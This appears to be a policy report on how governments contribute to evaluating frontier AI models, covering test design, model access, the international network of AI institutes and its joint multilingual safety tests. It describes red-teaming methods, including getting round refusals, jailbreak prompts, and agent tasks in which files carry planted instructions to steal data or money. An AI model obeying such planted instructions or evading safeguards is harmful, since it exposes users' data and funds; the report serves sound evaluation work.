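# How governments can take part in testing another country's frontier AI models: legitimacy, security and lessons from international standards

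## How frontier models are tested and which governments take part

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Only a few companies, most of them American, build such models. These companies test their own models, and since late 2023 a few governments have tested them too, looking mainly for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Such a test is usually called an evaluation. It examines what a model can do or how it behaves, and consists of tasks, a procedure for running them, a scoring method and an interpretation of the results. A benchmark is simpler. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models.

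Government testers mostly work in AI institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced AI. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI argued that it was needed in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025. An outside tester's check on a company's safety claims is more credible because the tester has no product to sell. A government tester can also use sensitive information about weapons and the people who want them. But AISI thought the science was too immature to certify a model as safe, even when test results were reassuring.

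### The parts of an evaluation

AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, cyber tests in which the model must find an item, the flag, in a target computer system. Even this simple test has several parts, and a different organisation could control each one.

AISI starts from a risk model, an account of how a given ability could lead to real harm, and writes tasks to match. The tasks need to cover many areas of hacking because a model's performance can vary greatly between them, so a poor score in one is weak evidence about the others. Companies can also write tasks. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark meant to help US agencies judge a model's risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the American institute.

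The next step is elicitation, or drawing out what the model can do. A language model alone only produces text. To attack a computer, it needs scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools, prompts it step by step and helps it recover from errors. Testers also rewrite prompts, adjust settings, retrain the model on related material or look for ways around its refusals. Two teams testing the same model on the same tasks can therefore report different scores, because the team that puts less work into elicitation may understate what the model can do. A team that tunes its scaffolding on the tasks it will later score will overstate the model's ability, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

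A model's test result can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on a single attempt has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily retry.

Tasks with a flag to find are easy to score because software can check whether the model found it. Open-ended chemistry questions are harder. For these, AISI has domain experts write a rubric that lists what a correct answer must contain, and an automated judge (an AI model that marks another model's answers) applies it. AISI then calibrates the judge against scores from human experts. Language models often do the scoring in automated evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The party that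 supplies the judge therefore introduces that model's biases into the scoring.

To interpret a model's score, AISI compares it with the scores of other models and with human baselines, using experts or novices depending on the feared attacker. The threshold, set above the baseline, is the level at which a result should lead to action. On a test of dangerous ability, a high score is the bad outcome. The United States has given the decision about this threshold to an intelligence agency. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Mingyan Liu objects, in the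 Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the same official both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies.

The last step is writing the report. AISI drafts as much of it as it can before the model arrives, including the form of its headline claims, because testing time is short and a team under pressure may otherwise change the question to fit the results. Deciding how much of the method to publish is harder. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for enough detail for readers to understand and trust a result, and Canada's institute accepts that evaluators should withhold dangerous material, such as test questions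 on weapons.

A ministry in one country could write test tasks in its own language, an institute in another could run the model on them, a company's automated judge could mark the answers, and a security agency could set the pass mark. Each of them would influence the result. Knowing that a government "took part" in an evaluation is therefore of little use without knowing which of these roles it had.

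### Levels of access to a model

What a tester can learn also depends on how much access it has to the model. Types of access can be roughly ordered from most limited to most extensive, but a tester may have some of the later types without all of the earlier ones.

| Level of access | What the tester can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Use the product as any customer would | Safeguards stay on, and the product may include other software besides the model |
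| Programming interface | Send thousands of automated queries, change settings, attach its own scaffolding | The developer may be able to record the test questions |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Measure ability that refusals would otherwise hide | Needs the developer's consent and careful handling |
| Internals | Examine the computations behind an answer | Needs specialist staff and usually the developer's help |
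| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Run and retrain a copy on its own machines | A stolen copy is beyond recall |

The third row matters a great deal for tests of dangerous ability. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about how much chemistry it knows. Someone who later gets round the refusal could use all of that knowledge. AISI therefore asked developers for a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse, as well as the version for customers. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off, retrain the model, and talk regularly with the company's engineers. It wanted assurances that companies would not log its tests, because logged questions could end up in the training data of a later model. This is known as contamination, and it makes a held-out test, one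 that the tester keeps secret from developers, less useful.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any government with enough computing power can download and test the model. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested Chinese models this way. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Access is harder to get for closed models, which include the strongest American ones.

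When a government can test a model matters as much as how deeply it can test. Pre-release access is permission to test a model before its developer offers it to customers or the public. The developer can then still change the safeguards or delay the launch in response to the findings, and the government has time to prepare its defences. A government without this access learns what the model can do at the same time as everyone else, including attackers. Even with access, time is short. AISI planned for three tiers of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and a fuller round with some manual work takes another one to two weeks. In worrying cases, experts examine the model intensively for several weeks. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access of up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. That is enough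 for the first two tiers, but a full examination could easily take longer, and a second government would have little time to test if it had to wait for the first to finish.

### The institutes and their Network

The main network of AI institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best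 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China, the home of DeepSeek and Z.ai, is not a member, and neither is India.

The Network works mostly on testing methods. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records what members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard may work differently from place to place. Members did not settle how much report templates should vary between tests, or what evaluators should keep confidential.

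The Network published its first guidance document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, elicit a model's capabilities and run tests (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The document, which the Network signs as NAAIMES (2026), does not cover building new evaluations, adversarial testing of safeguards or interpreting results, so it won't show a government how to write its own test or what score should worry it. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

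Individual members have addressed some of the gaps. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), argues that testers should examine whole applications as well as the models inside them, because people use the applications. A government can test applications without special access to the model. France's institute advises testers with little money or staff to identify which decision a test would inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The members have also run joint tests. But the Network's published aims don't give members the right to examine an unreleased model, so an institute needs an arrangement with the developer to do so.

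### What CAISI does

CAISI has more such arrangements than most. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate the companies' models before and after release. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of the US government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which foreign staff would ordinarily need special permission to enter.

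A developer can sign agreements with more than one government. Microsoft made an agreement with AISI at the same time, and said it also planned to work with other institutes through the Network. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, as saying that institutions like CAISI and AISI have security expertise that companies lack. These arrangements are voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory licence.

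The order shifted some of the work towards the security agencies. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, while the NSA is central to the classified programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. Officials had finalised the cyber tests earlier that month without immediately saying what the tests would measure or how results would be reported, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information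 on AI Testing Framework*. Allied governments may have seen more in private, but there is no public text from which anyone else can judge the American tests.

By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though much of its published work carries the older abbreviation. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The story also reported that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems performed. The center still issues guidance on method. Critics quoted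 in the story fear that political or commercial pressure could soften its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists, among the center's duties, representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The body that tests American models is therefore also responsible for arguing against such regulation. Its measurements may still be excellent, but this gives foreign regulators a further reason to want to check them.

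### Effects abroad, access at home

A company can offer the same model in dozens of countries on the same day. The model could help someone break into a hospital's computers anywhere, and if its safeguards are weak in Swahili or Korean, the people affected may live far from the engineers who tested it in English. Yet permission to examine a closed model before release depends on the developer and its home state, the state whose law governs the developer. Britain has a large institute and agreements of its own, which most governments lack, but even it became caught up in a dispute over access in 2026.

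A government other than the home state might contribute tests, language expertise or staff, run the model on its own premises, or help set the pass mark. Nearly all of these contributions involve sending something sensitive across a border, such as an unreleased model, a held-out test or a finding that would help an attacker, so the parties also have to decide what must be kept secret and from whom. Another open question is who will accept the result if they neither ran the test nor saw all of the evidence.

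## Ways a government can add its tests to an evaluation run by others

A government that cannot run a model can still shape the test, but its influence depends on which decisions it gets to make. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content authority from framework authority. A government with content authority supplies tasks, data or languages within rules set by someone else. A government with framework authority sets those rules, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Whoever controls the computers, the funding and access to the model has what the paper calls infrastructure authority.

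They applied these ideas to twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for infrastructure never got beyond partial independence. This result follows partly from the definitions, since an evaluator must be able to run and repeat a test to count as fully independent. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical finding. Still, the distinction between designing a test and being able to run it is useful for comparing the five main ways a government can contribute.

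### Publishing an open benchmark

The government can publish the tasks, answers and scoring code online. Anyone can then run the benchmark, including the model's developer before release, and publish a score. Whoever runs it also scores the answers, and may choose their own automated judge for open-ended ones. Nobody has to use the benchmark, so the government may get no results. If a company does use it, the government may see only a single number in the launch announcement.

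A government can publish its tests, which takes little work and lets outsiders find mistakes. The main drawback is contamination, which happens when a model is trained on the published tasks. ISED, the Canadian innovation department, proposes keeping some tasks private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. A much higher score on the public part suggests that the model saw it in training. But a developer can use published tasks to generate similar ones for training, so keeping a small share private gives little protection. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

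Whoever runs a published test can also change it, for example by rewording prompts or allowing more attempts. Version numbers and fixed scoring scripts make such changes easier to spot, but the government can't prevent them.

### Translating or adapting an existing test

A government can supply translated tasks, often along with native speakers to mark the answers. The organisation leading the evaluation usually runs the model and analyses the combined results. The government gets a result for its own language, and its staff may co-author the report. Kenya's staff, for example, co-authored reports on joint tests to which Kenya contributed Kiswahili translations and marking.

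A translated test keeps the assumptions of the original. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, but many of its tasks are adapted from English, so, as Adan and colleagues point out, a low score could reflect either a weak model or a test that did not transfer well. Human translation, which the IrokoBench project used, reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, an American test about phone scams might involve gift cards and calls from the tax office, while fraudsters elsewhere target mobile money. Rewriting the tasks around local fraud makes the test more relevant, but its scores are then harder to compare with the original's.

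### Handing over a private test

A government can instead give secret tasks and marking instructions to a host, the organisation that will run them. The host could be the developer, another country's AI institute or a private testing firm.

A government can give its test to the model's developer, which has the fullest access to the model and can run the test before release without asking anyone. The developer may also want the help. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, says that outside assessments can supplement a company's expertise and add independence. But the developer then sees the test. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil-language model, describes two ways this can spoil a test. Developers may use the model's failures to write new training material, or use its scores to choose between versions of the model. In either case, the test no longer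 gives an independent measurement. The government presumably wants the developer to fix the weaknesses a test uncovers, but it should keep some tasks back to check whether the fixes worked.

Another country's institute has no product to sell, but it needs the developer's cooperation. The UK institute cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The developer's home government can also interfere. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report in October that the Trump administration had dropped a request that American developers not give the UK institute unreleased models. While companies complied with such a request, the institute could not have run other governments' tests on those models either.

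A third option is to work through a private firm. Under an agreement with the US institute, Scale AI was to help design tests and run them for developers, who could choose whether to share the results with AI institutes. Scale AI hoped to set up similar programmes with other members of the Network. This arrangement saves a government from building its own testing facilities, but developers can withhold bad results. A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, suggests that companies send their private tests to outside organisations, which could run them on more models and share only the results. A government could send its own tests to these organisations too.

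Whoever hosts the evaluation, the parties need to agree on which results will be shared. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for privacy protection in AI agents that operate computer screens, has a private part that its creators run themselves using a fixed procedure, and they release only aggregate scores. They advise against running the private tasks if the model's provider can't adequately guarantee that it won't retain them.

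A government that hands its test to someone else needs more than aggregate scores, though receiving only those scores is a reasonable limit when the test's owner also runs it. The host might have dropped difficult tasks, shortened the prompts or run a faulty copy of the model, and the score could still look normal. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that faults in the way a provider serves a model can be hard to detect from aggregate results. The contributing government needs the transcripts (the full records of what the model received and produced), or at least the right to inspect them at the host's premises. It should also settle before the run whether it may publish without the host's or the developer's approval.

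### Lending experts to a joint design team

A government can contribute experts who help choose the tasks and write the marking rules. The lead institute normally runs the model, but marking can be shared. The experts return with skills and perhaps an early view of the findings, though publication usually needs everyone's agreement. Britain and Canada said in October 2026 that they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

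The arrangement fails if secrecy rules keep the visitors out of important meetings, or if the lead institute treats them only as suppliers of data. Adan and colleagues describe a medical study led from Barcelona that used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were credited as co-authors for collecting images, but none had a role in the design or analysis. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, so a need for expensive hardware did not keep them out. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including its metrics and scoring. A government could make this a condition of lending staff.

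### Helping to set the list of risks or the pass mark

A government can also propose a risk that evaluators should cover, or a score that should lead to action. Others then write, run and mark the tests. The government may receive no data, but a proposal that is adopted can influence many later evaluations.

Such proposals could cover risks that other evaluators miss. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that outside evaluators working with leading developers appeared to focus only on extreme risks and neglect other large-scale harms. A country worried about its payment system could easily find that nobody was testing for risks to it.

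Pass marks are harder for a foreign government to influence. The White House has not published its testing framework, so other governments can hardly comment on its thresholds. According to the AI Security Institute, even members of the Network have not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model. A government can still set a pass mark for its own purchases, or for the banks it regulates, if it can obtain a score it trusts.

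### Which tests a foreign government should develop

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the fullest guidance on who should write a test. It compares four approaches. An AI institute can develop the test itself, which protects classified information and keeps the work independent of the AI company but takes a lot of public money. It can work with contracted experts, who bring specialist knowledge but require more coordination. Public bodies, foundations or companies can fund outside groups, which allows more experimentation but makes quality harder to control. Or the AI company can write the test, using its expertise and access, though it has an obvious conflict of interest.

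The memo sorts candidates for developing a test in two steps. The first is to identify who is capable, which depends on the expertise and money the test requires, whether it uses classified information, and how much access to the model its developers need. The second is to choose the most suitable of the capable candidates. Speed matters if harm could come soon, and independence matters more as the potential harm grows. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, suitability also depends on whether a public body would notice if the resulting test didn't work, and how long that would take.

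A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep access to the model, so the memo assigns it to AI institutes and other public bodies. Tests of cyber misuse that need only a model's inputs and outputs can draw on expertise outside government, so the memo recommends funding several outside groups and possibly requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify.

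The memo mostly considers a government choosing among organisations at home, but its criteria also work for foreign governments. Which tests a foreign government can develop depends mainly on access to the model. Some tests are "model neutral", meaning that they can be written without access to the particular model being tested. A foreign government with the right expertise can develop these, and it may know more than anyone else about local languages, laws or payment systems. Tests that require repeated work on one model's internals suit institutes in the countries where frontier companies are based. The memo suggests that those institutes might develop and run highly critical tests on behalf of other governments. That would be efficient, but the other governments would have to trust both the test and the result.

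A foreign government seems independent of the developer because it doesn't rely on it for income. But it may have a different conflict of interest if it wants to promote a competing company at home. The host's staff will also find it harder to verify the test if they can't read the language of the tasks. Both problems are reasons for the government to document its test thoroughly and let outsiders check it.

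### An example: 300 tasks on mobile-payment fraud

Suppose a country's central bank and its payment operator have written 300 tasks on fraud against the national mobile-payment system, in the country's two main languages. In 200 tasks, the model receives a request a fraudster might make, such as writing a text message to persuade someone to "return" a transfer that never arrived. In the other 100, it receives tools and a mock version of the payment app, and must try to take money from a test account. The government is a good author for this test by the Oxford Martin criteria, because the test depends on local expertise and doesn't need a particular model. The government has no access to unreleased models, so it asks a foreign AI institute to act as host.

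At intake, the government sends a description of the test and a few invented examples, but not the tasks themselves. It explains how experts checked the tasks and what decision the result will inform, in this case whether banks should let customers connect AI assistants to their accounts. The host checks that its agreement with the developer allows it to run another government's tasks. The parties then agree in writing who may see the tasks, who may keep them, what the government will receive and when it may publish. They also agree to test one version of the model with the normal safeguards and one with reduced safeguards.

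The host then screens the tasks. Reviewers who speak the two languages read all 300 and remove 20, some because they are near-duplicates, some because experts disagree about the correct answer, and a few because they contain details of real customers. The host also confirms that the mock app is not connected to the real payment network.

The trial run starts with five tasks on a model that is already public. It might show that the mock app logs the model out too quickly, which would have made its score misleadingly low. The host then uses more tasks to adjust the prompts and settings, and keeps the rest untouched for the final score. As a starting point, the Network's guidance suggests using 70–80% of a test for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 280 tasks, that would leave about 70 for the final score. For a model that succeeds about half the time, the 95% margin of error would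 be roughly ±12 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/70)). But the guidance adds that the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than their share of the test. The host therefore tunes on 75 tasks and keeps 200 for the final score, which reduces the margin to about ±7 points.

Before running the tests, the host freezes the prompts and settings and gets the developer to promise not to keep the tasks. The host then runs the 200 tasks several times on each version of the model, because answers vary between attempts. It keeps complete logs and records the exact versions of the model and the test code.

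Software can mark the mock-app tasks by checking whether money has left the account. For the written answers, the central bank's fraud team prepares a rubric and an automated judge applies it. The team also marks a random sample without seeing the judge's marks. The parties compare the two sets of marks separately for each language, since good agreement in one could hide poor agreement in the other. In one of the Network's joint tests, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. If the judge does badly in one language, people mark all the answers in it. These markers should record more than pass or fail, as the UK AI Security Institute concluded from joint testing. A model that refuses to write a scam message and a model that tries but writes nonsense both fail to help the fraudster, but only the refusal shows that the safeguards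 worked.

Suppose the normal version completes 18% of the tasks and the version with reduced safeguards completes 61%. The safeguards block most of what the model can do, but a fraudster who gets round them would have a capable assistant. The report should also give separate scores for the written and mock-app tasks, with wider margins of error because each group has fewer tasks than the full set.

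ISED distinguishes three audiences for such findings: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. In this case the public report contains the scores, margins of error and method. The central bank also receives the transcripts. The developer gets a detailed account of the weaknesses, with examples from the 80 tasks used in the trial run and tuning. Disclosing those tasks does little harm because they can no longer give an unbiased score. The 200 scored tasks stay secret so that they can be used to test the next model.

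A year later, the payment operator changes its login process, which makes 30 tasks outdated. The government replaces them and issues the test as version 2, while earlier scores stay listed under version 1. If future models complete nearly all the tasks, or if the tasks leak, the government will have to write a new test.

### Rules for accepting and retiring tests

One government and one host can negotiate these steps as they go. But a host that receives tests from many governments needs published rules, because without them a technical objection will be hard to tell from a political one. Existing guidance already covers most of what these rules need.

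The host could use a simple eligibility rule and accept tests from any public body or any organisation that a public body has accredited. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest accreditation as a way to raise quality among outside developers. The contributor should name a contact person, state the purpose of the test, declare any interest in the result and show that it has the right to use the data. For a private test, *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting evaluations, also includes questions about what share of the data is held out, how the private set is used and how often its owners refresh it.

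Quality checks should establish whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. The Network's guidance advises evaluators to inspect the tasks by hand where possible and to check the difficulty, variety and number of items. Evaluators should also check the answer key, even for a well-known test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

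A host could reasonably reject a test because:

- the tasks duplicate a test it already runs, or are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models;
- nobody can mark the answers reliably;
- the material contains personal data or dangerous information that the host can't protect;
- the developer will not guarantee that it won't retain the tasks.

The last of these is a reason to postpone the run, not to discard the test. A developer's dislike of the subject should not be an accepted reason. Requiring the host to give written reasons would make it harder to reject a test on that ground unnoticed.

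The appeal rules that San Joaquin and colleagues propose for withdrawn benchmarks would also suit rejected tests. These include a contact person, a timeline for a decision and a review board of independent experts. The benchmark's owner can also propose a partial solution, which for a rejected test could mean running only the sound tasks. An appeal can correct a host's mistake but can't make a developer provide its model.

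The same paper gives seven reasons for retiring a benchmark. Models may have reached the top of the scale or memorised the answers. The data may be unbalanced or contain too many errors. The task may have become irrelevant, its assumptions may no longer hold, or the meaning of its terms may have shifted. Some faults need only a corrected version, while an irrelevant task usually means retiring the whole benchmark. In both cases the owner should explain how to interpret old scores and announce the change where it first published the test. The paper also proposes letting governments retire benchmarks written by others, with the same right of appeal. This matters when a host's contributors no longer maintain their tests.

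The table compares the routes. The entries are typical, and the terms of a particular agreement could change them.

| Route | Control | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open benchmark | Full control of the original tasks, none over who runs them or how | Moderate to write, low afterwards | None, except for any tasks held back |
| Translation or adaptation | Language and local content; others usually set the scoring | Low for translation, higher for rewriting | Low if the original is public |
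| Private test given to the developer | Tasks and proposed marking rules; the developer controls the run | Moderate | The company under test sees the tasks |
| Private test given to an institute or testing firm | Tasks and, if agreed, marking; the host controls the run | High, because of screening, negotiation and marking | High if neither host nor developer retains the tasks |
| Experts on a joint team | Shared design; the lead institute usually has the final say | Scarce specialist staff | Depends on what visiting staff may see and take home |
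| Risk list or pass mark | Part of the framework if others adopt the proposal, none over individual tasks | Little money, much negotiating time | Low for public lists; secret thresholds shut outsiders out |

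## The Network's joint tests: what was run and who controlled it

The Network has published reports on three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Members ran the tests more to learn how to test models together than to learn about particular models. The models are now well behind the frontier, so the scores matter less than how members divided the work and what they learned about testing. None of the reports describes a test of an unreleased model, and most of the models had downloadable weights. Members could therefore largely decide among themselves who would run the tests.

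### November 2024: one model in three laboratories

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, a pilot, in October and November 2024, shortly before the Network's first meeting. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the given text can't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU compares a model's performance in 14 languages. Members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for strong models, but this didn't matter for comparing procedures.

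On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British and American margins of error were ±0.6 points or less, so a reader of any one result could not have known that a fault of this kind could move a score by six points.

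The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.7. Singapore gave four examples and basic instructions and got 77.5, while Britain gave basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. The scores differed because the teams had put different amounts of work into elicitation, and they concluded that reporting results for several prompting strategies describes a model better than any single score.

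Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the American team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. Members discussing the results suggested working with native speakers to make such tests fairer.

### February 2025: ten languages and a French cyber benchmark

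The second exercise brought in those native speakers. Singapore and Japan led a strand on whether safeguards work in different languages, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the language strand in detail. The strand tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The models appear in the results only as Model A and Model B.

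Singapore assembled 699 English prompts from three existing datasets. They covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means wording prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Members translated the prompts or checked machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran the models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its testing software, and an automated judge marked the answers. Singapore also wrote the marking guide for human annotators. Native speakers at the participating institutes marked the same answers in one to three languages each, and their marks took precedence over the automated judge's. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese in their own computing environments.

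Annotators found 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of Model B's. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B.

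The automated judge disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the model began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

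A government that supplies annotators also has some influence over what counts as harm, even when another government has written the rules. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for a Hong Kong audience but marked the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, one prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer made sense, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

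For the cyber strand, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and on an internal benchmark that France had developed. Japan and South Korea translated cyber tasks to see whether the model's hacking ability depended on the language of the prompt. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 attempts on Cybench in English and Korean, and 130,000 on the French benchmark, ten for each of its 13,000 prompts. The summary gives no success rates. Other members analysed the transcripts, and Japan made its own comparison of Japanese and English results on Cybench.

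France's part in this is an example of one government giving another a private test to run. The members agreed on prompts and settings beforehand and used one piece of software, Britain's Inspect. They found that this saved much of the time they had spent reconciling results after the pilot. But it also produced only one set of results, whereas the fault in Singapore's first GSM8K score had come to light because three institutes ran the same test and got different answers.

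### July 2025: agents that leak data, commit fraud and hack

The third exercise tested agents and was the Network's largest so far, with nine of the ten members taking part. Singapore led one of its two strands, on data leakage and fraud, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

In Singapore's strand, two agents each received 156 tasks in nine languages. Hindi was new, while Cantonese and Malay had dropped out. The tasks put the agent in one of three situations:

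- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes by refusing.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a planted instruction to steal data or money. The agent passes by ignoring or refusing the instruction while still doing the original job.
- The request is harmless but vague or unexpectedly risky. For example, a list of messages to post online might include a password. The agent passes by asking for clarification or leaving out the sensitive part.

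Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, which France contributed. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools the agent needed for them. Singapore ran the main tests, while France and South Korea ran variations with other models and settings.

Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%. In the second exercise, the best pass rates for particular groups of tasks were about 99%, but the tasks and models were different, so the fall is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. There was no consistent pattern across languages. Each result came from a single run, and a two-percentage-point difference between languages represents about three tasks.

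A low pass rate in this exercise could mean several things, because agents failed if they refused a harmless request or couldn't operate their tools. Poor ability could also make agents look safer. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but only partly finished it because they couldn't handle the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. France recommended breaking down the overall pass rate by type of situation, and South Korea recommended reporting refusals separately.

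The tools also made translation harder. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the code that looked it up, the tool would fail. Adapting the tasks well to a local setting required further decisions. For example, when Singapore's team put Kenya's tasks into Hindi, it replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

#### Where the automated judges failed

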